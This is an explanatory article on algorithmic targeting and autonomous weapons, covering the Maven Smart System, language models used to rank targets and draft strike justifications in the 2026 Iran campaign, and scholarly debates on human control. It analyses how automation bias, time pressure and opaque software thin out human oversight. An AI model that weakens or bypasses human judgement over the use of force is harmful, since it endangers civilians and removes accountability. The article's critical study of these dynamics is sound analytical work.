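# Military autonomy, human agency and the accuracy claims behind algorithmic targeting

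## What are military autonomy, algorithmic targeting and accuracy?

Military autonomy is the capacity of weapons and other military machines to carry out tasks without a person steering them from moment to moment. Its most disputed form is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Algorithmic targeting is the broader practice of using automated data analysis to find, classify, rank or propose targets, whether a person or a machine then releases the weapon. A pilot who bombs a building because a program put it on a list is taking part in algorithmic targeting, even if the aircraft has no autonomy.

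Supporters of military autonomy and algorithmic targeting often say these technologies make attacks more accurate. "Accurate" can mean that a missile lands where its crew aimed it, that an analyst recognised a building correctly, or that the building was something an army may lawfully attack. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that military claims of accuracy confuse hitting the chosen target with choosing a lawful one.

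### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is a sequence of six jobs, and software now has a part in all of them. The jobs are finding a possible target, identifying it, designating it for attack, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. Armies divide this work into stages in different ways. US forces, for example, teach find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

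*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, is a useful walk-through of algorithmic targeting. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, wrote the fictional story as a warning. It included an absent translator and a three-minute deadline to make the weak points visible, so the story doesn't show how often things go wrong. But Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

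In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country from which enemy forces have launched attacks. The search starts with satellite images, which algorithms scan for changes. In a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then draws a geofence, or virtual boundary, around the building and logs every phone that crosses it.

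Identification begins when a phone enters the boundary and sends a text. Software intercepts and translates the message, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst on duty cannot read the dialect. Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man, whom Airwars names Christo. Another program uses call records, social media contacts and facial recognition cameras to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo scores 7, and the system classifies anyone who scores 7 or higher as a member.

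Target designation is the decision to attack a given person, object or place. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind Christo's score, checks only part of it and confirms the score. The army then considers Christo a valid target. The deadline raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The decision is up to the commanders, who quickly approve and send a surveillance drone. Recognition software labels the objects in the drone's video as crates. It labels the four people loading them as men of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave.

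Real systems also help commanders plan the attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the US military's Maven Smart System in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Stanley showed how a few clicks turn something on the screen into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and officers use it to help choose which aircraft or other asset should make the attack. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the proposals cover the line of attack and the munitions.

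During a strike, software has long guided missiles to the point their crews chose. In an autonomous weapon, software also selects the target. Analysts then assess the strike, using images and reports to determine what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. Klare writes that Maven can also process these damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes, so the next cycle can begin immediately.

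### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Maven is one, and so is the software the analyst in the Airwars story uses to watch the town. Neither fires anything, whereas an autonomous weapon system can fire without a person first approving the particular target.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may track, prioritise and home in on targets by itself, but it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on one tank column its crew picked out is therefore semi-autonomous,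 while a missile that searches an area for any tank of a certain model and attacks what it finds is autonomous.

Public debate more often describes autonomy in terms of a loop. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon needs a human decision before each engagement. With a person *on* the loop, it engages targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it; the Pentagon calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. With people *off* the loop, or out of it, nobody supervises the weapon after activation.

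Real weapons do not always fit a single level or definition of autonomy. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch, and *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), an article on the blog of the law journal WJLTA, places it between the upper levels of autonomy. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the official definitions because many other weapons meet more than one of them, depending on the mode their crews use. It gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets, artillery and mortar shells.

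It is a common belief that US policy requires a person in the loop. It doesn't. The phrase appeared nowhere in the older version of the directive, which did not ban autonomous weapons either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 revision keeps the approach. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some uses, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base. (Campaigners and many governments prefer another standard, meaningful human control, whose content is also in dispute.)

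Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the official definitions need an update, but not a complete rewrite, as the Pentagon pushes to build AI into its weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

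The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a decision-support system that proposes thousands of targets to officers can be used without the senior review that a new type of autonomous drone would need.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The same rules of war apply whatever tools an attacker uses, and three of them matter most for targeting.

Distinction means that armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians as such. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

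Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Precautions are all the feasible steps an attacker must take before and during an attack to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. The duty continues after an attack is approved. Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that forces must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military.

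The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack all require knowledge of what is on the ground and some judgment. For example, no sensor can measure whether expected civilian harm is "excessive" or whether a precaution is "feasible".

### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose planners mistake a clinic for an enemy command post. They enter the clinic's coordinates, and the missile lands within three metres of the aim point.

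Weapon accuracy is how closely a weapon lands to its aim point, and in this case it was excellent. Engineers can measure it on a test range without knowing anything about who is inside the building.

Identification accuracy is how often a person or system puts people or objects in the right category. The planners misidentified a clinic as a "command post", and a better missile would only have made the clinic's destruction more likely. A single strike gives just one success or failure, so to measure a rate, someone has to check many identifications against what the buildings really were.

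Category validity is whether the category matches the people or places that may lawfully be attacked. Suppose the planners' software now searches for "sites that enemy fighters visit regularly" and flags the clinic because wounded fighters go there for treatment. The clinic fits the category, but treating the wounded does not make it a lawful target. The software could be 100% accurate at finding such sites and still send missiles to protected places. Labels such as "militant" or "affiliated with" raise the same problem when applied to people, because an armed group may have cooks, clerks and relatives around it who take no part in the fighting.

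Outside observers can find the errors hard to tell apart because they see only a destroyed building. In February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since been converted to civilian use. That would be a failure of identification, however precise the missile was.

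### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the best-documented American programme of algorithmic targeting, began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team in a two-page memorandum. He did so because drones over Iraq and Syria were recording more video than analysts could watch. The Department of Defense referred that year to millions of hours of footage.

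In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work instructed the team to organise the labelling of video so that algorithms could learn from examples, then obtain the computing power, and then fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The first products would detect objects in drone footage, classify them and alert analysts, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The initial list had 38 classes of object. Work did not mention target lists or the choice of weapons, but Suchman reads the detection and alerts as support for weapons targeting from the start.

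According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members, its software was soon in use against ISIS, and military intelligence users strongly praised it. Google was a contractor. SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) recounts that details of Google's role had spread among its employees and then to the public within a year of the memorandum. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

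The project carried on with other companies, especially Palantir, a data-analysis firm with long experience of intelligence work. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split Maven between several offices, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the Chief Digital and AI Office. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, grew well beyond video. It now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on shared maps, and it also tracks targets and recommends weapons.

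The Maven contracts also grew, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In May 2024 they were worth $480 million over five years and at first covered five of the military's 11 combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field). A year later, the ceiling was nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

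The system gained a language model in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude was added. Klare writes that commanders can use the combination to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance. A ranking is advice about whom or what to attack first, which goes well beyond drawing boxes round trucks in a video. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its work because, in Klare's account, the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By May 2026 the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic.

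On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that this is "as permanent a position as a program can get". Feinberg promised stable funding, stricter testing and clearer accountability. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, thought the new status would push the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected while Maven was informal.

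The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who linked the growth to the war with Iran, in which US forces struck some 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status as a program of record might shift its use from sharing information and suggesting targets for people to review to helping commanders direct attacks. The official considers these uses fundamentally different. It has also become harder to learn who is in charge of Maven. In the autumn the Pentagon renamed the responsible office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leadership from the public website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s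 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

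## Is autonomy changing how people direct force in war?

Officers still approve the strikes that the Maven Smart System helps them plan, so formally people direct force much as they did before. Scholars disagree about how much control that approval gives officers. Some think people and machines now make the decision jointly. Others think air defence crews gave up most of their control decades ago, and still others think easily produced machine predictions make human judgement matter more. Scholars also disagree about who leads when people and machines work as a team.

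These scholars mostly debate the many cases in which a person and a machine both have a part in directing force. Few worry mainly about machines that escape all control. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a collection of academic essays, describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility.

### Autonomy as a property of the whole arrangement

People usually talk about autonomy as something a person or machine either has or lacks. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, calls this understanding essentialist and contrasts it with a relational one, in which autonomy results from the relations that make independent action possible.

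In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) apply relational thinking to weapons. Suppose a drone that nobody is steering finds a tank. Engineers chose the drone's sensors, other people labelled the pictures that taught its software to recognise tanks, and an officer set the search area. With different labels or a different search area, the same drone would find different things. The officer, in turn, could not search the area without the drone. In her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman concludes that autonomy is a capacity "enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies". Anyone who wants to settle questions of autonomy and responsibility should therefore study the whole weapon system, including the people in it.

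Suchman's argument that automation changes more than the speed of war starts from how soldiers follow rules. An order cannot cover every situation in advance, so whoever gives it assumes that soldiers will use judgement on the spot. The rule of distinction relies on the same kind of judgement. Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which is little help to a programmer who needs a procedure for recognising one. Suchman argues that designers must specify unambiguously when a machine should act. If she is right, then once a machine takes over identifying people, designers have to make in advance the judgements that the rule left to soldiers, or nobody makes them.

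She borrows a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s during the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Testers can use a simulation to check whether a program does what its specification requires, but only experience in conditions close to real use can show whether the specification suits the actual battle.

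An obvious objection is that designers of machine-learning systems no longer write the rules one by one. Suchman answers that a learning system still depends on the datasets available to it. Her answer was more convincing in 2016, when she made her case to diplomats in Geneva, than it is now that language models follow vaguely worded instructions in many other fields. But a system that can interpret an instruction may still be unable to recognise a civilian through a drone's camera.

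In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) develops a similar idea called distributed agency, where agency means the ability to make choices and act. Decision-support software lets analysts search more data than they could ever read, but it leaves out much of the context they need to understand how people behave. Its designers have also built their own choices into it, so the resulting decision is not wholly the analyst's or the software's.

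Bode places working practices on a spectrum from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. Lack of time, too much data and automation bias push a practice towards the machine end. She worries more about software that nominates targets than about software that processes data. She also doubts that a human in the loop guarantees control. The person who approves a strike may have only a nominal role, with the important choices already made when someone prepared the data.

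A sceptic could object that agency is distributed in a similar way with every weapon. A gunner in 1916 also relied on spotters, and on maps and range tables made by other people. If all agency is distributed, we cannot use the term to identify what has changed. The spectrum helps, but it has a machine end even though Bode rejects the idea of machine agency separate from human processes. To place a real practice on the spectrum, researchers would need a more ordinary test, such as whether the officer had the time and information to reach a different decision.

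The relational view also doesn't have to lead to a ban. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* (2024) also holds that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and in what context, but concludes that no blanket verdict on autonomous weapons follows. Suchman (2015) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*. She wrote that because human action is increasingly inseparable from technology, there is an urgent need to put human deliberation back at the center of life-and-death decisions. Her conclusion depends on a moral premise about who should decide to kill, which does not follow from a description of how people and machines are connected.

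### Does AI leave room for moral judgement?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes the stronger claim that the logic of AI systems gradually leaves people less room for moral agency, even when a person formally makes the decision. She argues against the common view that weapons are neutral tools that do whatever their users want.

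She takes her account of moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this view, operators act as moral agents only if they see themselves as such, know enough to foresee the likely results of a decision, and reach it by a process that is their own and free of undue influence.

Schwarz thinks AI weapons interfere with all of this. People who work with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. They also cannot easily see why the software picked a target. In one of her examples, a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs relied on the background, because the wolves in the photographs were more likely to be standing on snow. An operator who gets a dubious order from a commander usually knows something of that commander's training and prejudices, and can object. The operator has much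 less basis for objecting to a neural network's recommendation.

Speed makes the problem worse. Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships, completes its work in a few seconds. Schwarz thinks software that predicts and recommends also creates a sense of urgency, so its users feel they should act rather than deliberate. She fears that soldiers who seldom have to make hard moral decisions will lose the ability to make them. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1954 that people might come to think it better to leave difficult moral decisions to machines.

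Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, examined a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of fighter aircraft, drones and software. In one scenario, the operator sees two vehicles from above. The software labels one of them a Russian air defence vehicle with a probability of 83%, marks what it has classified as a radar and a cannon, and offers buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The designers want operators to understand why the software selected a target. But operators lose most of the speed gained from automation if they click through the checks for every object, and they have to trust the software if they skip them. Hälterlein and Weber add that a red square around a radar does not explain how the software arrived at that label.

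Much of this depends on speed, though, which commanders often choose. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away has to act quickly, but staff planning tomorrow's strikes on buildings could take an hour over each one. Schwarz allows that training and long experience might overcome the habit of quick reasoning, although she points out that frequent software updates may change a system before its users have understood it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks critics like her idealise human soldiers. Her evidence is good on fast and opaque systems, but it doesn't establish that AI in general has this effect.

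### Older weapons and today's norms

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) look to a longer history for changes in how people direct force. They define a norm as a standard of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. Governments can negotiate norms, but militaries can also create them without debate through how they design, test and use their weapons.

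*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, an earlier article by the same pair for E-International Relations, uses air defence as its main example. Air defence systems have automated much of the finding and tracking of targets for decades, and some leave their crews only seconds to decide. Each time a military fields such a system and nobody objects, a low level of human control seems a little more normal. By the time diplomats try to define meaningful human control, soldiers already follow an unspoken definition that any formal one has to compete with.

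In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet after misidentifying it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot did nearly everything by itself and left only the final launch decision to the crew, who lacked the information to doubt the system's identification. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and Bode and Huelss ask whether any operator could meaningfully supervise that. They cite a 2017 count of at least 154 weapon systems in use with some autonomous support for targeting.

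Remote warfare has similarly affected decisions about whether to use force. According to Bode and Huelss, access to armed drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. To justify it, those states reinterpreted legal standards such as imminence, which concerns how close a threat must be before a state may act against it. On this account, Maven continues a long trend, and people who watch only for machines to take over will miss the changes already under way.

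It is less clear how far these precedents reach. Unlike a suspected militant on a list, an incoming missile has a distinctive signature and may kill the crew within seconds. Suchman sets aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from unmanned devices. A lack of objection also does not always mean approval. Bode and Huelss write that nobody questioned the use of the Patriot after its fatal errors, but they also cite a Pentagon advisory panel which found that the system had too much autonomy. Governments also sometimes write the rule first, and Bode and Huelss's book includes the example of blinding lasers, which states banned before the weapons were fully operational.

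### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-makers. In Georgia Tech's summary of their argument, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how best to act in line with one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because they are used together with prediction, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink.

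The vehicle on the European demonstrator's screen shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, *B* the benefit of destroying a real air defence vehicle, and *H* the harm of destroying something else by mistake. On a simple calculation of expected value, an attack makes sense only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

With *p* at 0.83, the harm has to be less than about 4.9 times the benefit. The software supplies only *p*. Someone still has to decide how bad it would be to hit a school bus, and whether the data behind the 83% deserve any trust. The law also sets limits that the formula leaves out, such as the duty to verify the target. When software makes many more predictions, officers face this choice many more times a day.

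Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that armies can count on good data and clear judgement in war. In the abstract of their article, which Mind Matters (2022) reprinted, they predict that armed forces that adopt AI will become more complex, because they need people and procedures to deal with data and judgement, and that their enemies will try to attack both. The result would be uncertainty, friction and constant controversy instead of rapid robotic wars. In a passage that the website OODA Loop quotes, they call the overall effect of AI on decision-making "indeterminate": organisations will make more predictions, but won't necessarily perform better.

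An article from CSIS argues that the line between machines that predict and humans who judge will become increasingly blurred. Hälterlein and Weber point out that in a busy street, the demonstrator's software would probably have to highlight only the vehicles above a certain probability. This supports the CSIS argument, because whoever sets that cut-off makes part of the judgement, perhaps years before the attack and without knowing where it will take place.

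Goldfarb and Lindsay could be right that good judgement matters more than ever, and Schwarz could also be right that officers are exercising less of it, because an increase in the value of judgement doesn't ensure that officers use it more.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as an image for teams in which people provide judgement and direct machines that provide speed, sensors and strength. In *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Macak and Jensen (2017) found several forms of centaur in the Pentagon's third offset strategy, a plan to gain an advantage over rivals partly through automation and AI. One of Scharre's examples is C-RAM, a rocket defence system. It can engage targets without supervision, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly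 forces.

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) replace the centaur with the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. In a minotaur team, the machine sets the tasks and people carry them out. They point out that AI has advanced faster at thinking than robots have at moving. Software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to rank targets. When they wrote, robots still struggled with mud, snow and the inside of buildings, and armies needed people to haul ammunition and repair engines. It may therefore be easier to automate officers' work than privates' work.

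In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to collect and where to find it. It stores goods wherever that saves time, so the workers could not find them without it. Sparrow and Henschke expect something similar in combat, even if nobody decides to put a machine in command. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a person as a threat. The software behind it draws on sensors the soldier cannot see, and it has usually been right. A soldier who ignores it puts the rest of the squad at risk, so after a while its advice has the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's own example, is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it.

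Sparrow and Henschke think minotaur teams might win battles and reduce deaths from friendly fire. They still feel that something is wrong with a machine sending people to their deaths, and they consider Kant's principle that we should never treat people solely as means. But human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to say exactly what makes a machine's order worse.

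Sparrow and Henschke concede that whether a system looks like a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad that takes its orders from software is a minotaur, but if the team also includes the human officer who commands the software, it is a centaur. Similarly, a driver who obeys every instruction from a satnav has still chosen the destination. The labels are therefore useful only if whoever uses them specifies which decisions they cover, such as the choice of war aims or of the next building to bomb.

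### Causes, responsibility and description

The claim that AI reorders human agency can be about description, causes or responsibility, and scholars often slide from one to another.

As a description, it sensibly implies that investigators should look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. If they interview only the officer who approved a strike, they may never find the person who last updated the target database. But this advice would have been just as good in 1916, so it doesn't show that anything has changed.

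A causal claim goes further, because it implies that with different software, or none, the same officers would have chosen different targets, attacked fewer or taken longer to decide. Schwarz's argument about moral agency is largely causal, and so is Bode's worry that practices come to favour the machine. Researchers need comparisons to test such claims, for example between similar headquarters with different software, because philosophy alone cannot settle them.

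Hälterlein and Weber think it inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for errors that come from poor data, arbitrary cut-offs and screen design. Bode uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a process over which they have little influence. This does not shift any of the blame to the machine. If a wrong map led to the destruction of a clinic, we would ask who drew it, who failed to correct it and who relied on it without checking. Weber and Suchman still hold humans accountable for killing, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command. If many people helped to produce a decision, more of them may have to answer for it. Hälterlein and Weber admit that it is still unclear how to do this fairly when nobody in the network acts independently of the rest.

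### What real operations could show

Goldfarb and Lindsay make forecasts, as do Sparrow and Henschke. The others mostly don't, so for them the table shows what their arguments imply.

| View | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Suchman; Bode | A change in the data or the screen changes which targets officers approve, even with the same officers and rules | Officers reach much the same decisions whatever software they use |
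| Schwarz | Officers question fewer proposals as software becomes faster and harder to understand, even after training | Trained officers with enough time regularly catch wrong targets |
| Bode and Huelss | Crews lose control in practice before any government announces a new policy, and militaries call the new software routine | Governments set firm limits first, and militaries adapt to them |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Headquarters need more people to manage data and weigh options, and enemies try to corrupt the data | Headquarters shrink and perform just as well |
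| Sparrow and Henschke | Software sets the tasks and the pace, and soldiers seldom depart from them | Soldiers often change or refuse what the software proposes |

Some evidence fits more than one row. The number of Maven users has grown rapidly, as one might expect if AI creates more work for people. But the new users could also be doing what software tells them, as workers do in an Amazon warehouse.

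Approval rates have the same weakness. If officers accept 98% of the targets that software proposes, the software may be very good, or the officers may not be checking. It would be more useful to know how many of the wrong proposals the officers caught, and how much time and independent information they had for checking.

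## What do people still decide when software proposes the targets?

Officers who use the Maven Smart System still decide whether, when and how to attack each target. How much control that gives them depends on what they have time to check and whether the software shows them the important facts.

### One target on the screen

Suppose a drone films a long vehicle beside a warehouse. A computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) labels the vehicle a missile launcher and puts a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this process, drawing on the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

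If the analyst confirms the launcher, it appears on a shared map with other potential targets. Maven's Middle East version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on more now. A language model can search thousands of past detections for patterns and help analysts work out what the enemy intends. Air Force Times reports that Claude, the model in Maven at the start of the Iran war, also drafted a legal justification for each strike.

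The software then proposes aircraft and other weapons, and an officer compares them by distance, fuel and how soon they could strike. The officer picks one, gives the order and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, according to Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, people used eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

People can step in at each of these points, but some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. Outsiders cannot inspect Maven, so the table is based on public descriptions of it and on how such software generally works.

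| Step | What the operator sees | What may stay hidden | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box and a label on an image | Objects the model missed | The image itself, and other sensors that cover the same place |
| Background on the site | A summary and a rank | Reports the model left out, and the age of the records it used | The original reports and their dates |
| Choice of weapon | Several ways to strike, with times and distances | Reasons to wait, or not to strike at all | Who else is nearby, and whether the target will still be there tomorrow |
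| Approval | A case for the strike, perhaps with a draft legal justification | Evidence that never reached the file | Whether the evidence supports the case, ideally with someone who did not prepare it |

An analyst who looks closely may see that a supposed missile launcher is a crane. An out-of-date record is harder to spot because it can look the same on the screen as a current one, and such records apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab. The draft legal justification is also a weak check if the same software wrote it and ranked the target, because the draft and the ranking probably rely on the same data and so share its errors.

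The Pentagon has not said how long its officers spend on each target, but the number of targets gives a rough idea.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports the total number of targets struck on the first day, as given by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The later totals come from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* and Rudaw reported the first of these, and successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) contain the rest.

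| Time since the start | Targets US forces struck | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Caine, in New Kerala |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | CENTCOM, in WDEF |
| About 100 hours | Close to 2,000 | CENTCOM, in Gulf News |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | CENTCOM, in Rudaw |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | CENTCOM |

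*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of a much higher early figure of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, of which xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000. Both numbers appear to result from misunderstandings. The first may come from FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), which estimates that the United States, Israel and their allies used 5,197 munitions in that time, including interceptors fired at incoming missiles.

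The claim about Grok seems to come from a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes a sworn statement in which Stanley wrote that Maven had "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and praised Grok for making operations more efficient. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) adds that Stanley listed targeting among Grok's uses in Maven. An account reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the Justice Department credited Grok itself with enabling the 2,000 strikes.

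But 2,000 is roughly the total number of targets that US forces struck in those four days. Grok can hardly have proposed them all, because US forces worked on the first day from a target list that CENTCOM had kept for years, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The share that language models proposed is still not public. The closest available figure comes from a Washington Post report, cited by Air Force Times, that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, though some of those may have been generated without a language model.

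Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, has given larger numbers, but they are for capacity. In GZERO Media (2026), she puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them.

It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS's explainer on Maven describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Manson was more careful and told Tech Policy Press that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". After the tenth day, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Crews needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance, but CSIS also suspects that the old target list was running out. New targets take longer because someone has to identify them, confirm the identification and plan the attack.

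### Minutes per target

Suppose *R* people each review targets for *H* hours a day and do nothing else, and each target gets one review. If US forces strike *N* targets a day, the average time for a review, in minutes, is

*t* = 60 × *R* × *H* ÷ *N*.

The real number of reviewers is not public, so the table starts with 20, about the size of the targeting cell that used Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that this cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The table also includes a case with 200 reviewers and assumes 12-hour shifts. Its last row uses a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which Vision of Humanity traces to these exercises, and treats every decision as a target.

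| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| Busy day after the tenth | 500 | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| First day | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Maven's capacity with language models | 5,000 | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, all day | 24,000 | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |

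Some of the assumptions are generous, because reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject and a targeting cell has other work to do. If review took a quarter of the day, the first-day average for 20 people would fall from 14 minutes to less than four.

Other assumptions are too strict. CENTCOM may have had hundreds of reviewers, and officers may have spent days on some targets on the old list long before the war. For those targets, the date of the last check matters more than the minutes available on the first day.

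An average also doesn't distinguish the targets that appear during the fighting. Caine said on 8 April, according to LatestLY, that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time and US forces attacked them immediately. At about 105 a day, 20 reviewers could in theory have given each of them more than two hours, but a mobile launcher may drive off in ten minutes, however many reviewers are free.

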